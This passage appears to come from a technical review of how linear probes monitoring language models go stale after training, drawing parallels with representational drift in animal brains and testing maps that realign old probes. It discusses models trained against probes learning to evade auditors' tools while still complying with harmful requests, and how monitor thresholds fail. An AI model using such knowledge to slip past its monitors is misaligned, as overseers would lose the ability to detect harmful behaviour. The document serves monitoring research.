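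Rupa and Andy then added a penalty to the training loss, here written for one layer:

penalty = λ · average of [w · (h_memorised − h_paraphrase)]²

They refitted w regularly, every 25 steps in Pythia-70M. A shift common to both texts cancels out in the difference, so it can't lower this penalty as it lowered the frozen probes' loss.

In one test of the trained Pythia-70M, a new probe had an accuracy of 0.000 at the last layer. Rupa and Andy argue that training had reversed the signal without erasing it, because flipping every prediction would give 1.000. They rightly warn that a score below chance doesn't prove erasure, but it doesn't prove that the information survived either, because leaving one text out can produce the same score.

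Suppose there are seven pairs of texts, and training has made the seven differences between memorised text and paraphrase average to zero. If one pair is left out and its difference is d, the other six must average −d/6. A probe that follows this average points opposite to d, so it classifies the left-out pair backwards. The same happens for every pair, so accuracy is zero even if the memorised texts have nothing in common. Flipping the predictions would fix this test but wouldn't help on an eighth text. Testing on memorised texts that took no part in the training would show which explanation is correct.

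The penalty also acted only on the last token, and new probes trained on activations averaged over all tokens still scored between 0.914 and 0.955 in layers three to five. When Rupa and Andy applied the penalty to those averages instead, the scores fell to between 0.548 and 0.568, even after they flipped any predictions that scored below chance. The best non-linear classifiers still reached 0.702 to 0.789, so some information may have survived in a form that linear probes can't use. With so few texts, however, classifiers can score high even on shuffled labels, and the best of several will often look good by chance.

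### The dispute over training on internal measurements

In 2025, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes the objection that a model may learn to evade the tools auditors rely on without behaving any better. The results with frozen probes fit this concern, since the training loss reached zero while the models kept complying with harmful requests.

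Nanda (2026), in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, defends this research. Nanda considers the strongest objection to be that developers need interpretability as a held-out test, and that training on it would spoil the test. Nanda replies that all training optimises some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that only experiments can show whether internal measures are worse than others. Nanda also guesses that after a network is trained against a frozen probe, a new probe would probably still work. Regularly refitted probes worry Nanda more, because training against them might produce models that are hard to probe at all.

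The harmfulness experiments support the first guess. They give less support to the worry about refitted probes, since new probes lost at most 0.04 AUC at the best layer. But training lasted only 50 steps, and the KL penalty limited how far the model could change. Rupa and Andy's results are closer to what Nanda feared, because after training on token averages, new linear probes could no longer find a clear signal in the middle layers.

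The two studies' results may differ because their losses act on different texts. The harmfulness loss acts on the model's own answers and is low if those answers are benign, so the model can still represent other people's harmful texts as harmful. Rupa and Andy's loss acts on the memorised texts and is low only if their representations resemble those of their paraphrases along the probe's direction. How often developers refit the probe may therefore matter less than whether the loss directly penalises the distinction auditors want to read.

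Even a successful refit answers only part of the objection, because it needs labelled examples. Auditors would most want a held-out test for behaviour that nobody can label reliably, such as well-concealed deception. Nanda doubts that current lie detectors are good enough for this anyway, and the results for Qwen illustrate the difficulty. New probes fitted to examples of instructed lying had an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 on more examples of that kind, but only 0.69 to 0.72 on MASK. The original model's probe had an AUC of only 0.73 on MASK, so most of this weakness existed before the model was trained against a probe.

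## Recordings from animal brains read by old and new decoders

Neuroscientists began comparing old and new decoders because of a puzzle about memory. Several teams reported that the neurons involved in a learned task changed how they responded, even while the mouse kept doing the task well. Many researchers blamed experimental error, according to The Transmitter's *What ‘drifting representations’ reveal about the brain*. Perhaps the electrodes had slipped and started recording different cells.

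The suspicion was reasonable, because a linear decoder has one weight for each recorded neuron. If the equipment picks up a different neuron in the same place a week later, the old decoder applies that weight to the wrong neuron's activity and fails, even if nothing in the brain has changed. Researchers therefore had to show that they could follow the same neurons for weeks.

### A month in the same maze

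In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) followed neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of five mice for about a month. This region helps turn what an animal sees into movement. The mice ran through a T-shaped maze in virtual reality, where white or black walls at the start indicated whether to turn left or right at the end. The researchers used calcium imaging, in which active neurons light up, and matched cells between days by position and neighbours.

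The mice had already learned the task and kept performing it almost perfectly. On any one day, many neurons were each active at a particular place in the maze. Over the following weeks, some of them became active at a different place or stopped being place-specific, while other neurons became place-specific, so the share of place-specific neurons stayed about the same. After about 20 days, most neurons whose activity had been clearly related to the mouse's behaviour had lost or changed that relationship.

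The mice probably needed this changing activity. In a separate group, suppressing the area reduced correct turns from about 85% to just above chance, even weeks after learning, although the suppression may have spread to neighbouring areas.

A decoder that distinguished the two kinds of trial got worse as the gap between days grew, but it stayed above chance. Driscoll and colleagues explain this by noting that many cells gained or lost a preference for one kind of trial, but only about 5% switched to the opposite preference. Suppose a decoder weights its cells equally and has a separation d′ of 3, which gives an AUC of 0.983. If half the cells lose their preference but stay equally noisy, d′ falls to 1.5 and the AUC to 0.856. If half reverse their preference, they cancel out the rest and the AUC falls to 0.5. A new decoder can also use cells that have gained a preference, so it need not get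 worse when other cells lose theirs.

### Decoders for one day and for many days

Rule and colleagues reanalysed the recordings from four of these mice (the fifth had too few cells), decoding continuous quantities instead of the kind of trial. Decoders fitted and tested on the same day, with at least 200 cells, had these average errors:

| Quantity | Same-day error | Error at chance |
|---|---|---|
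| Position in the 4.5-metre maze | 47.2 cm | about 150 cm |
| Speed | 9.6 cm/s | about 20–25 cm/s |
| Viewing angle | 13.8° | about 20–30° |

To compare days, the researchers kept only the cells they could follow throughout. This left 101 to 146 cells per mouse, recorded in 7 to 10 sessions over 7 to 15 days. Decoders fitted to a single day got worse as the tested day got further from that day. But one decoder fitted to all the days together was only slightly worse than a separate decoder for each day.

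The researchers trained this multi-day decoder using labelled data from every day they tested it on, so it is not a frozen probe. It shows that one set of weights could work on all those days, but not that anyone could have found those weights on the first day.

The multi-day decoder did much worse on simulated data with random drift of the same size, losing accuracy faster than it did on the real recordings. The real drift lay mostly along directions in which activity already varied from trial to trial. But it overlapped more than chance would predict with the directions that encode the task, so a fixed decoder should eventually fail.

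Rule and colleagues then asked how much a decoder's weights would have to change to keep up. They fitted weights M_d for each day d by minimising

(1 − λ) Σ ‖x_d − M_dᵀz_d‖² + λ Σ ‖M_{d+1} − M_d‖²

where x_d is the quantity to decode and z_d is the neural activity. The first sum measures decoding error and the second measures how much the weights change between sessions. With λ = 0, every day gets its own fresh decoder, and as λ approaches 1, the solution approaches one decoder for all days. Changes of about 12–25% per session were enough to match the fresh decoders.

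### Near-complete change in the olfactory cortex

Old decoders performed much worse in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (2020). Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues implanted electrodes in a part of the mouse brain that processes smells and followed 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days. Every eight days, they presented four or eight odours, seven times each. The strength of the neurons' responses was very consistent within a day (R² = 0.94), but the earlier responses barely predicted those recorded 32 days later (R² = 0.08).

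In the three mice tested with eight odours, a linear classifier fitted on the first day was close to chance accuracy by day 32. Classifiers fitted and tested on the same day became only modestly less accurate over the month, so nearly all of the old classifier's decline was due to drift without loss.

Slipping electrodes are an unlikely explanation for the drift. The electrical signature of a typical neuron had a correlation of 0.97 with its own signature 32 days earlier, compared with 0.31 between different neurons on the same day. Losing track of neurons would also have affected responses to both familiar and unfamiliar odours, but responses to odours that the mice smelled daily drifted less than half as fast as responses to unfamiliar ones (0.4° against 0.9° per day) in the same neurons and sessions.

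Training on several days didn't help here. A classifier fitted to 56 trials from days 0 to 24 was right 26% of the time on day 32, while one fitted to 56 trials from day 24 alone was right 30% of the time (guessing gives 12.5%). This is consistent with the result from the parietal cortex, because Rule and colleagues included the test days in the training data and covered at most 15 days. But a decoder trained on several past days may still fail on the next one, and the same could happen to a safety probe fitted to several old checkpoints of a language model.

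The slower drift for familiar odours fits Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's prediction that representations of frequent inputs change more slowly. When the daily exposure stopped, drift sped up again to 1.0° per day. But Wilam found no such relationship in a code model, and the review *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) cites a hippocampal study in which regular exposure to the same environment made drift faster.

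### A shifting baseline in human visual cortex

*Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time* (Roth and Merriam, 2023) describes a change in people that may be much easier to correct. Roth and Merriam analysed brain scans of eight people who had viewed thousands of natural images over about a year. The scans measured activity in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons. They fitted a model that predicted each voxel's response from the image, the reverse of decoding, and tested it on other sessions.

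The model's R² fell in all eight people as the gap between sessions grew, but the correlation between its predictions and the actual responses didn't fall. A constant offset between predictions and responses lowers R² but doesn't affect correlation. Subtracting each voxel's average response in each session removed the decline in R², so most of the drift was in the voxels' baselines.

Different voxels shifted by different amounts, which gradually changed the pattern of activity for each image, but the dissimilarities between images stayed stable. If the shift is the same for every image, a linear decoder needs only a new constant, like the monitors whose thresholds stopped working although their AUC stayed stable. However, Roth and Merriam didn't fit decoders, and they couldn't rule out that the baselines moved because people became less alert as they got used to the scanner.

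### Changing connections and readers that adapt

Researchers disagree about why representations drift. Many attribute the drift to changes in synapses, the connections between neurons. If those changes alter what a population's activity represents, the brain areas that read that activity have to adapt.

Rule and colleagues simulated a decoder that, after each prediction, changes its weights in proportion to its error and the activity of each input. With weight changes of about 10% per day, it performed about as well as the multi-day decoder. With simulated random drift, the same accuracy required changes of 93% per day. But each update requires the prediction error, so this decoder depends on something like a continuous supply of labels.

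Micou and O’Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, designed an adaptive decoder that needs labels only on the first day. In their simulation, each neuron responds most to a preferred direction, and neurons with similar preferences tend to be active together. If a neuron stops being active with one group and joins another, the decoder can infer that its preference has changed. The decoder can get only the differences between preferences from these correlations, because rotating all the preferences by the same angle would leave the correlations unchanged. It therefore combines the correlations with its estimates from the previous day.

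At the same overall rate of drift, the adaptive decoder always did better when a few neurons changed abruptly than when all of them changed slightly, because noise can easily hide a small change but not a large one. It stayed accurate long after a fixed decoder had fallen to chance, and it lasted longer with larger populations of neurons, but its errors accumulated.

Micou and O'Leary then looked for jumps in real recordings. They attributed 73.6% of the changes in Driscoll's parietal data to sudden jumps, and 57.8% of those in recordings from mouse visual cortex, where drift is slower. They had predicted more jumps where drift is faster, but the difference between the two areas could be due to chance (p = 0.127), and the experiments used different tasks. The jumps would make adaptation easier, but they are not evidence that the brain adapts in this way.

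### Changing excitability and a reader that stays fixed

In Haimerl and Machens (2025), *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, by contrast, the brain's own reader doesn't need to adapt. They simulated 2,592 neurons with fixed connections and varied only their excitability, meaning how much input each neuron needs before it fires. The neurons inhibit one another, so when one becomes less excitable, its neighbours receive less inhibition and take over part of its role, which shifts the stimuli they prefer. A reader with fixed weights can still recover the input accurately from all the neurons together.

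A decoder fitted to one simulated day still got much worse on later days, because it had learned how the signal happened to be spread across the neurons that day instead of the fixed weights that would have worked on every day. A general decoder trained on many days recovered much of the accuracy of a fresh one. An old decoder's failure therefore doesn't prove that the system's own reader would fail too.

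Multi-day training failed in the olfactory cortex, which is weak evidence against a general decoder there. The test used only four training days and 23 neurons per mouse, which may be too few to find one. Haimerl and Machens propose a more direct test, based on how far a neuron's preferred direction drifts. Excitability alone should move it only a limited distance, whereas in their simulation of noisy synaptic learning, it eventually drifted anywhere.

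### Changes in what the animal looks at

The brain may also receive different input each time, even when the experimenter shows the same thing. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* reports an experiment in which 14 adults viewed images freely in six sessions over about three weeks. Their gaze became more concentrated and gradually moved to different parts of repeated images. The researchers then dimmed the parts of each image that people had looked at less and gave the results to an artificial vision network with fixed weights. Activations in all four of the network's main stages differed more between sessions that were further apart.

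But the change in gaze was tiny, with the time between sessions explaining only about 0.1% of the variation in how much gaze patterns differed. The experiment also included no brain recordings, so it shows that gaze can produce drift but not how much of the drift in real brains gaze explains. In the parietal recordings, trials with similar running behaviour had more similar activity, but this effect was small compared with the change over weeks.

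These explanations can all be partly right, and how much each contributes may differ between brain areas. Van der Veldt and colleagues find the fastest drift in the hippocampus and areas that combine information, and generally slower drift in areas close to the senses or to movement. Some representations hardly drift. For example, neurons in monkeys that respond to faces can keep their preferences for months.

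### How far the comparison with artificial networks goes

In artificial networks, as in brains, many units share the information, old decoders can fail while fresh ones work, and stable behaviour doesn't guarantee a stable representation. But the measurements are much cleaner in artificial networks, because a researcher can record every number at a layer with almost no noise and give two checkpoints exactly the same prompt. That rules out the changes in input that occur when an animal shifts its gaze, although a new chat format can similarly change the input around the prompt.

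Brain recordings capture only a small sample of the cells, and the sample changes. Rule and colleagues extrapolated from their data that recording more cells would probably improve decoding. A fresh decoder may therefore perform poorly because the information is in cells nobody recorded. The sample may also hide some drift. Driscoll's method could detect a cell only when it was active, so an analysis that required every cell on every day could leave out cells that fell silent on some days.

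Van der Veldt and colleagues use "drift" more narrowly, for changes in representation that leave performance on a task unchanged, and call other changes learning or forgetting. By that definition, the mouse experiments resemble continued training on familiar data more than fine-tuning that changes how a model behaves. Their review cites theoretical work suggesting that new tasks speed up drift in artificial networks, but also a mouse study in which new environments slowed it down. When two of Driscoll's mice learned new cues, the day-to-day rate of change stayed about the same.

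Finally, training normally adjusts an artificial network's later layers together with the earlier ones they read from, while an outside probe stays fixed. Nobody yet knows whether the brain areas that read a drifting population of neurons adapt to it or can use fixed weights. Micou and O'Leary call for experiments that record the population and the areas that read it at the same time.

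## Realignment experiments: when a map between checkpoints restores an old probe

A frozen probe can't adjust when the network changes, but a fitted map can translate the new activations back into the old coordinates. In some experiments, the map restores nearly all of the probe's original performance. In others, it restores only part of it, or it restores the probe's ranking of examples but leaves the decision threshold wrong.

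### Fitting the map

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose N inputs. They need no labels, but they should resemble the inputs that the probe will monitor.
2. Run each input through both checkpoints and record the activations at the probe's layer and position. Stack them in two matrices, X_old and X_new, so that row i of each comes from the same input. Subtract the averages, μ_old and μ_new, from the rows.
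3. Find a matrix M that brings X_new M as close as possible to X_old.
4. For a new input with activation h′, compute Mᵀ(h′ − μ_new) + μ_old and apply the old probe to the result.

The least-squares method minimises ‖X_new M − X_old‖² + λ‖M‖². The solution is

M = (X_newᵀX_new + λI)⁻¹ X_newᵀX_old

With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares. With a positive λ, which penalises large entries in M, it is ridge regression. M and the two averages together give an affine map.

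The Procrustes method minimises the same error but allows only a rotation or reflection, meaning a matrix Q with QᵀQ = I. Since Q can't change the length of any activation, the error is smallest when X_new Q overlaps most with X_old. To find that Q, write X_newᵀX_old as USVᵀ, its singular value decomposition, and take

Q = UVᵀ

*Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) uses this method to transfer a classifier's output layer from one network to another. It also gives the correction to the constant, without which the old threshold would be wrong. In the notation used here, the realigned probe has weights w̃ = Qw and constant b + w · μ_old − w̃ · μ_new.

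A low-rank map is a compromise between leaving the activations unchanged and allowing them to change in every direction. One form is M = I + ABᵀ, where A and B have only r columns, so the map changes the activations in at most r directions.

The sheared activations from the theory section show how much the choice of map can matter. Training turned (x, y) into (x + y, y), and the old probe read the first number. Suppose x separates the classes with d′ = 3, as in the earlier examples, and y is unrelated noise with the same overall variance as x. The frozen probe then has a d′ of 1.46 and an AUC of 0.848. The best rotation turns its score into (2x + y)/√5, which recovers half of the lost separation, raising d′ to 2.23 and the AUC to 0.942. An affine map recovers x exactly and brings the AUC back to 0.983.

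Multiplying the least-squares solution by w shows where the missing labels come from:

Mw = (X_newᵀX_new + λI)⁻¹ X_newᵀ(X_old w)

The last factor, X_old w, is the list of scores that the old probe gave to the old activations, apart from a constant. So the realigned probe is a new probe fitted by ridge regression with the old probe's scores as its targets, and it learns the old probe's mistakes too. If the old probe responded to alarming vocabulary instead of harmful intent, a good map will restore its response to vocabulary.

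### How much of the change is rotation

Dingeto fitted an affine map on about 7,000 pairs for the story networks described earlier. The map restored the old probes in all nine cases, but only three appear to involve a later checkpoint of the same network. The other six moved probes between networks trained from different seeds.

Each activation has 256 numbers, so each output of the map has 257 unknowns. With about 27 pairs per unknown, a fully flexible map had little room to overfit.

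Dingeto then restricted the map to see how much flexibility it needed. Maps of rank 1 and rank 4 recovered almost nothing, and rotation alone recovered about half. Restoring nearly all of the performance required a non-orthogonal change (one that stretches or shears) of rank 16 to 64. So the network had changed in many directions, and the change was not the pure rotation that the theory of drift predicts for simple linear networks trained with a penalty on large weights.

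This breakdown covers just three pairs of networks, and only one is a pair of checkpoints from the same training run. The small networks had also received little training. A language model after light fine-tuning might need a much simpler map, or a different kind of map.

### Duan's repairs and their success rule

Duan tested realignment on language models after fine-tuning, in 216 combinations of model, property, update, layer and probe version. Of these, 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111 using prompts that were not in the test. Each map was specific to one model, update and layer, so all the probes at that layer could share it.

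The success rule was lenient, so a perfect record under it is weak evidence of full recovery. A repair counted as a success if it regained at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. Read literally, the second condition would accept a map that lowered a probe's AUC from 0.90 to 0.71. In the full benchmark, about 69% of the probes with a big drop after fine-tuning were still at 0.70 or above before any repair, and no refusal probe fell below 0.70.

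The AUCs are much better evidence. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, and 51 of their 54 combinations needed repair. Realignment brought their AUC to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. For harmful requests, 27 of 54 combinations needed repair, and AUC after realignment was 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951 originally. Duan calls these the "best" label-free results, so they may be slightly optimistic if they were chosen using the test data.

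Two controls tested whether the repair depended on a correct map. One replaced the fitted map with a random rotation, and the other fitted the map to mismatched pairs, in which the old and new activations came from different prompts. Both made the probes much worse than no repair, as expected, since a stale probe for personal information still had an AUC of about 0.71 and a random map should push it to 0.5. The controls only rule out a trivial success, so the quality of the map has to be judged from the recovered AUCs.

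Duan also reports that no probe needed its scores recalibrated. The rule made this almost inevitable, because it looked only at AUC.

### Thresholds after realignment

Shire and Kim noted that Duan gives no method for fitting the map, so they tried both ridge regression and Procrustes, fitted on stored harmless prompts. They kept the old thresholds, which should flag 1% of harmless prompts, and counted how often the actual rate differed from 1% by more than a factor of 1.5.

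| Updates | Ridge map, off target | Procrustes map, off target |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly base to instruction-tuned | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Mostly between instruction-tuned versions | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Their own LoRA fine-tuning | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

The AUC passed Duan's staleness test in every case, although it had also passed before realignment.

Shrinkage is one likely reason the ridge map performed poorly. On new prompts, the map predicts only part of the variation in the old scores, so the realigned scores are less spread out. If their standard deviation falls by a fifth, a threshold that was 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean is now 2.91 above it, and the false-alarm rate drops from 1% to about 0.2%. The advantage of Procrustes is tentative, since Shire and Kim found that which map did better at other layers depended on how strongly they had regularised the probe.

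Resetting the threshold is easy by comparison. Shire and Kim ran their stored harmless prompts through the updated model and set a new threshold for the unchanged probe. Across the nine comparisons in the first row, the average false-alarm rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. These probes had lost almost no AUC, so they needed a new threshold but no map.

Realignment can also fail to restore the AUC. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study that followed OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B through post-training. Label-free alignment closed much of the gap between frozen and fresh probes, but its performance sometimes levelled off below the fresh probe's and sometimes fell below the frozen probe's.

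### Moving probes between different models

Mapping between models from different developers is harder than mapping between two checkpoints of one model, which share most of their history. Models from different developers share no weights, and their activations may not have the same length. Alpman and Altun (2026) studied this harder case in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, using six models from four families, which gives 30 ordered pairs. Their standard set of paired inputs, which they call anchors, was 600 sentences from SQuAD, a question-answering collection.

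The experiments mostly used mean-shift probes, whose weights are the difference between the two class averages. On three of the four core tasks, these probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance AUC of probes fitted directly to the new model after a Procrustes map. On the fourth, TruthfulQA, they kept about 86%. Logistic probes did worse on some tasks, such as detecting unsafe requests in XSTest, where they reached 0.91 compared with 0.97 for mean-shift probes. Logistic regression often gives weight to directions in which activations vary little, and those directions match poorly between models.

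A prompt-injection test compared the maps on unfamiliar data. (Prompt injection hides instructions to the model inside other text.) When the probe's training and test prompts came from the same collection, Procrustes and ridge regression scored 0.990 and 0.986. On a different collection the scores were 0.85 and 0.81. That collection had only 116 test prompts, so the gap is uncertain, but the four core tasks point the same way:

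| Map | Match on new anchors (cosine, 20,000 anchors) | Probe AUC, 600 anchors | Probe AUC, 20,000 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.65 | 0.882 | 0.891 |
| Ridge | 0.80 | 0.867 | 0.870 |
| Kernel ridge (non-linear) | 0.81 | 0.856 | 0.875 |
| Neural network | 0.79 | 0.842 | 0.849 |

Every alternative reproduced the old activations more closely than Procrustes did, yet carried the probes less well. More anchors didn't reverse the order.

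Alpman and Altun trace this to how ridge regression treats directions with little variation. Let s² be the anchors' variance along a direction multiplied by the number of anchors. Ridge regression then multiplies that direction by s²/(s² + λ). With λ = 10, a direction with s² = 100 keeps 91% of its size and one with s² = 1 keeps only 9%. This shrinkage hardly affects the average error, because 97.3% of the variance in the SQuAD anchors lay in the top quarter of directions. But the other directions held 19.6% of the squared weight of the TruthfulQA probes and 39.6% for MATH-500, where the probe separates hard problems from easy ones. A rotation leaves all lengths unchanged, so it can't shrink these directions.

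These results seem to contradict Dingeto's, where rotation recovered only half and more flexible maps did better. The amount and type of data could explain the difference. Dingeto had 27 pairs per unknown and stories from a single template. Alpman and Altun's activations had 4,096 numbers each, so 600 anchors gave about one pair for every seven unknowns, and 20,000 anchors gave only about five pairs per unknown. Their anchors also came from a different kind of text than the test prompts.

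One of their comparisons supports this explanation. They used ridge regression to predict the old probe's score directly, as described at the end of the section on fitting the map. With SQuAD anchors, this method's AUC was 0.034 lower than that of Procrustes. With unlabelled anchors from the same source as the test prompts, both methods had an AUC of about 0.90.

The choice of anchors mattered more than their number. A set of 600 prompts mixing prose, code, dialogue and other languages raised mean-shift AUC on the unfamiliar prompt-injection collection from 0.781 to 0.887, and did better than 5,000 SQuAD sentences.

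Transfer was much worse for sycophancy, here meaning that the model changes its answer to match the user's opinion. AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for mean-shift probes and from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic probes. The labels describe what each model does, and two models often behave differently on the same prompt, which no map of activations can correct for. The same problem could affect checkpoints if fine-tuning changes the behaviour that a probe was meant to predict.

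### Anchors as a coordinate system

Bakker and Louizos use anchors without fitting a map. They describe each activation by its angles to k anchor activations:

r(x) = [angle(h(x), h(a₁)), …, angle(h(x), h(a_k))]

They train the probe on these k numbers. If an update rotates all activations about the origin, including those of the anchors, the angles stay the same and the probe keeps working. A shift or shear changes the angles. Their "local" version uses one layer, and the "global" version joins several layers into one vector first.

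They tested both versions on the XSTest probes that went stale after refusal training. The table gives the average change in AUC on a 100-point scale.

| Model and update | Standard probe | Global anchors | Local anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, QLoRA, 256 examples | −9.3 | −4.2 | −7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, LoRA, 256 examples | −9.7 | −3.3 | −6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QLoRA, 256 examples | −4.8 | −0.1 | −6.7 |
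| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA, 256 examples | −8.1 | −0.3 | −13.0 |

Global anchors helped in every case, but local anchors made staleness worse on the 7B model, and did so again in both updates with 512 examples.

Resistance to rotation can't explain why the global version succeeded, because these tests kept the anchors' old activations, and a rotation changes the angle between a new activation and an old anchor. Recomputing the anchors with the updated model should restore that resistance. When Bakker and Louizos did this, the local probes on the 7B model lost only about half as much, but the global probes got worse in several settings. On the 3B model, for example, the global probes lost 6.5 points instead of 3.6 after LoRA on 512 examples.

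A more likely explanation is that the global version reads six layers at once, while each standard probe reads only one, so damage at one layer affects the global version less. A fairer comparison would give a standard probe the same six layers.

The anchors were also used to transfer probes between models, usually with moderate losses. However, probes that predict whether a model will solve a maths problem had an AUC of only 0.524 when transferred to GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.787. The information was therefore linearly readable in GPT-OSS-20B, but the transferred probes' rule didn't fit it.

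Alpman and Altun compared the global anchor method with Procrustes on their own tasks. With logistic probes, the median AUC was 0.712 for the anchor method and 0.820 for Procrustes. The comparison used different models throughout, so it doesn't settle which method is better after a small update to a single model.

### Aligning brain recordings

Neuroscientists have a harder version of this problem because they can't record how last month's brain would have responded to today's stimulus, and they may be recording different neurons. So they usually compress each day's activity into a few dimensions and align those instead.

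A common tool is canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which transforms two sets of signals linearly so that they correlate as strongly as possible. *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable* applies CCA to recordings from two people, made over 1,106 and 871 days, as they imagined reaching towards targets. The researchers aligned every pair of recording days, trained a classifier for the target on one day and tested it on the other. They concluded that the underlying activity stays stable for years. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* reduces the motor-cortex activity of three monkeys to ten dimensions and aligns sessions from different animals, much as others align different language models. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* credits its version of CCA to Gallego and colleagues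 (2020).

CCA needs matched rows, as the maps between checkpoints do. Since a brain never repeats a state exactly, researchers must match trials of the same movement, which uses some of the information that labels would provide. CCA is also flexible enough to find some correlation between unrelated signals, so it needs controls like Duan's mismatched pairs.

Rotation works for some recordings. In *Neuronal tuning to threat exposure remains stable in the mouse prefrontal cortex*, around 60% of the neurons were not active on every imaging day. The researchers reduced each day's activity to a low-dimensional, roughly circular shape and used Procrustes to match the shapes across days. However, a circle fits another circle in any orientation, so the shape alone can't determine which points correspond, which a decoder also requires.

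### Conditions for recovery

The table lists what an old probe needs in order to work again through an affine map.

| Condition | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh linear probe works on the new activations | Proved | The realigned probe is itself a linear probe, so it can't beat the best fresh one |
| The old scores are nearly an affine function of the new activations | Proved if exact, measured if approximate | The algebra of affine changes; Dingeto's nine cases and Duan's repairs |
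| The pairs vary along the directions the probe needs | Proved for directions with no variation, measured otherwise | Least squares can't learn from a direction that never varies; mixed anchors improved transfer |
| The old checkpoint or its saved activations are available | Proved | Each pair needs an activation from both checkpoints |
| The map is flexible enough but doesn't overfit | Measured | Rotation was too rigid for Dingeto and the best choice for Alpman and Altun |
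| The threshold is reset | Measured | Shire and Kim's false-alarm rates after realignment |
| The labels still mean the same thing | Measured between models, conjectured between checkpoints | Sycophancy probes transferred poorly |

The first condition rules out repair after a collapse like the one in Dingeto's other experiment. It isn't sufficient, as GPT-OSS shows.

The second condition requires the map to recover only the old probe's score, not the whole activation, and some error is tolerable. Suppose the realigned score equals the old one plus independent noise whose standard deviation is half that of the scores within each class. A d′ of 3 then falls to 3/√1.25, or 2.68, and the AUC drops only from 0.983 to 0.971.

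In wide models, the anchors often vary in too few directions. After subtracting the average, 600 anchors vary in at most 599 directions, which leaves at least 3,497 of 4,096 unobserved. Ridge regression gives zero weight to the unobserved directions. If the alignment text contains no harmful requests, the anchors may vary little or not at all along the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. This would be a good reason to include some suspicious prompts, even without labels.

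A team that plans ahead can store what it needs from an old checkpoint in little space. For 10,000 prompts, activations of 3,584 numbers each take up about 72 megabytes per layer at two bytes per number. To realign one known probe by ridge regression, the team only needs to save the old probe's score for each prompt, because the calculation uses nothing else from the old model.

The least settled condition is how flexible the map should be. A close match on new anchors is a poor guide to choosing a map, since Alpman and Altun's best-matching maps transferred probes less well. It seems reasonable to use a rotation when pairs are scarce or come from unrelated text, and a more flexible map when there are many pairs from the right source. But this is a conjecture based on a few experiments, and nobody has varied both factors on successive checkpoints of a large model.

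### How many labels realignment saves

Like realignment, refitting requires no new labels if a team still has its old prompts and labels that describe them. The refitted probe also isn't tied to the old probe's mistakes. Alpman and Altun recommend refitting in that case. Realignment is for teams that have deleted the prompts, aren't allowed to share them, or bought the probe from someone else. It is also more attractive when one map can serve many probes.

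Even without the old prompts, the saving can be small. Alpman and Altun counted how many labels a new probe needed to match one carried over with 600 anchors:

| Task | Labels needed to match the carried probe |
|---|---|
| Unsafe requests (XSTest) | at most 4 |
| Harmful requests (hh-rlhf) | 19 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 21 |
| Difficulty of maths problems (MATH-500) | 57 |

Averaging probes carried over from several models raised these figures to 6 for XSTest, 27 for TruthfulQA and more than 64 for the other two tasks. A map between checkpoints of the same model should be more accurate than one between different models, so it would probably be worth more labels. In Lee and Kondor's experiments, described earlier, even probes carried between different models matched or beat new ones trained on 500 labels.

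Someone also has to check that the repair worked, which requires labels. With 50 harmful and 50 harmless test prompts, an AUC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.03. Those 100 labels are more than a new probe needed to match the carried one on the tasks in the table. A team that has enough labels for a proper test can therefore often refit the probe too, using some of the labels for fitting and the rest for testing, and keep whichever probe scores higher.
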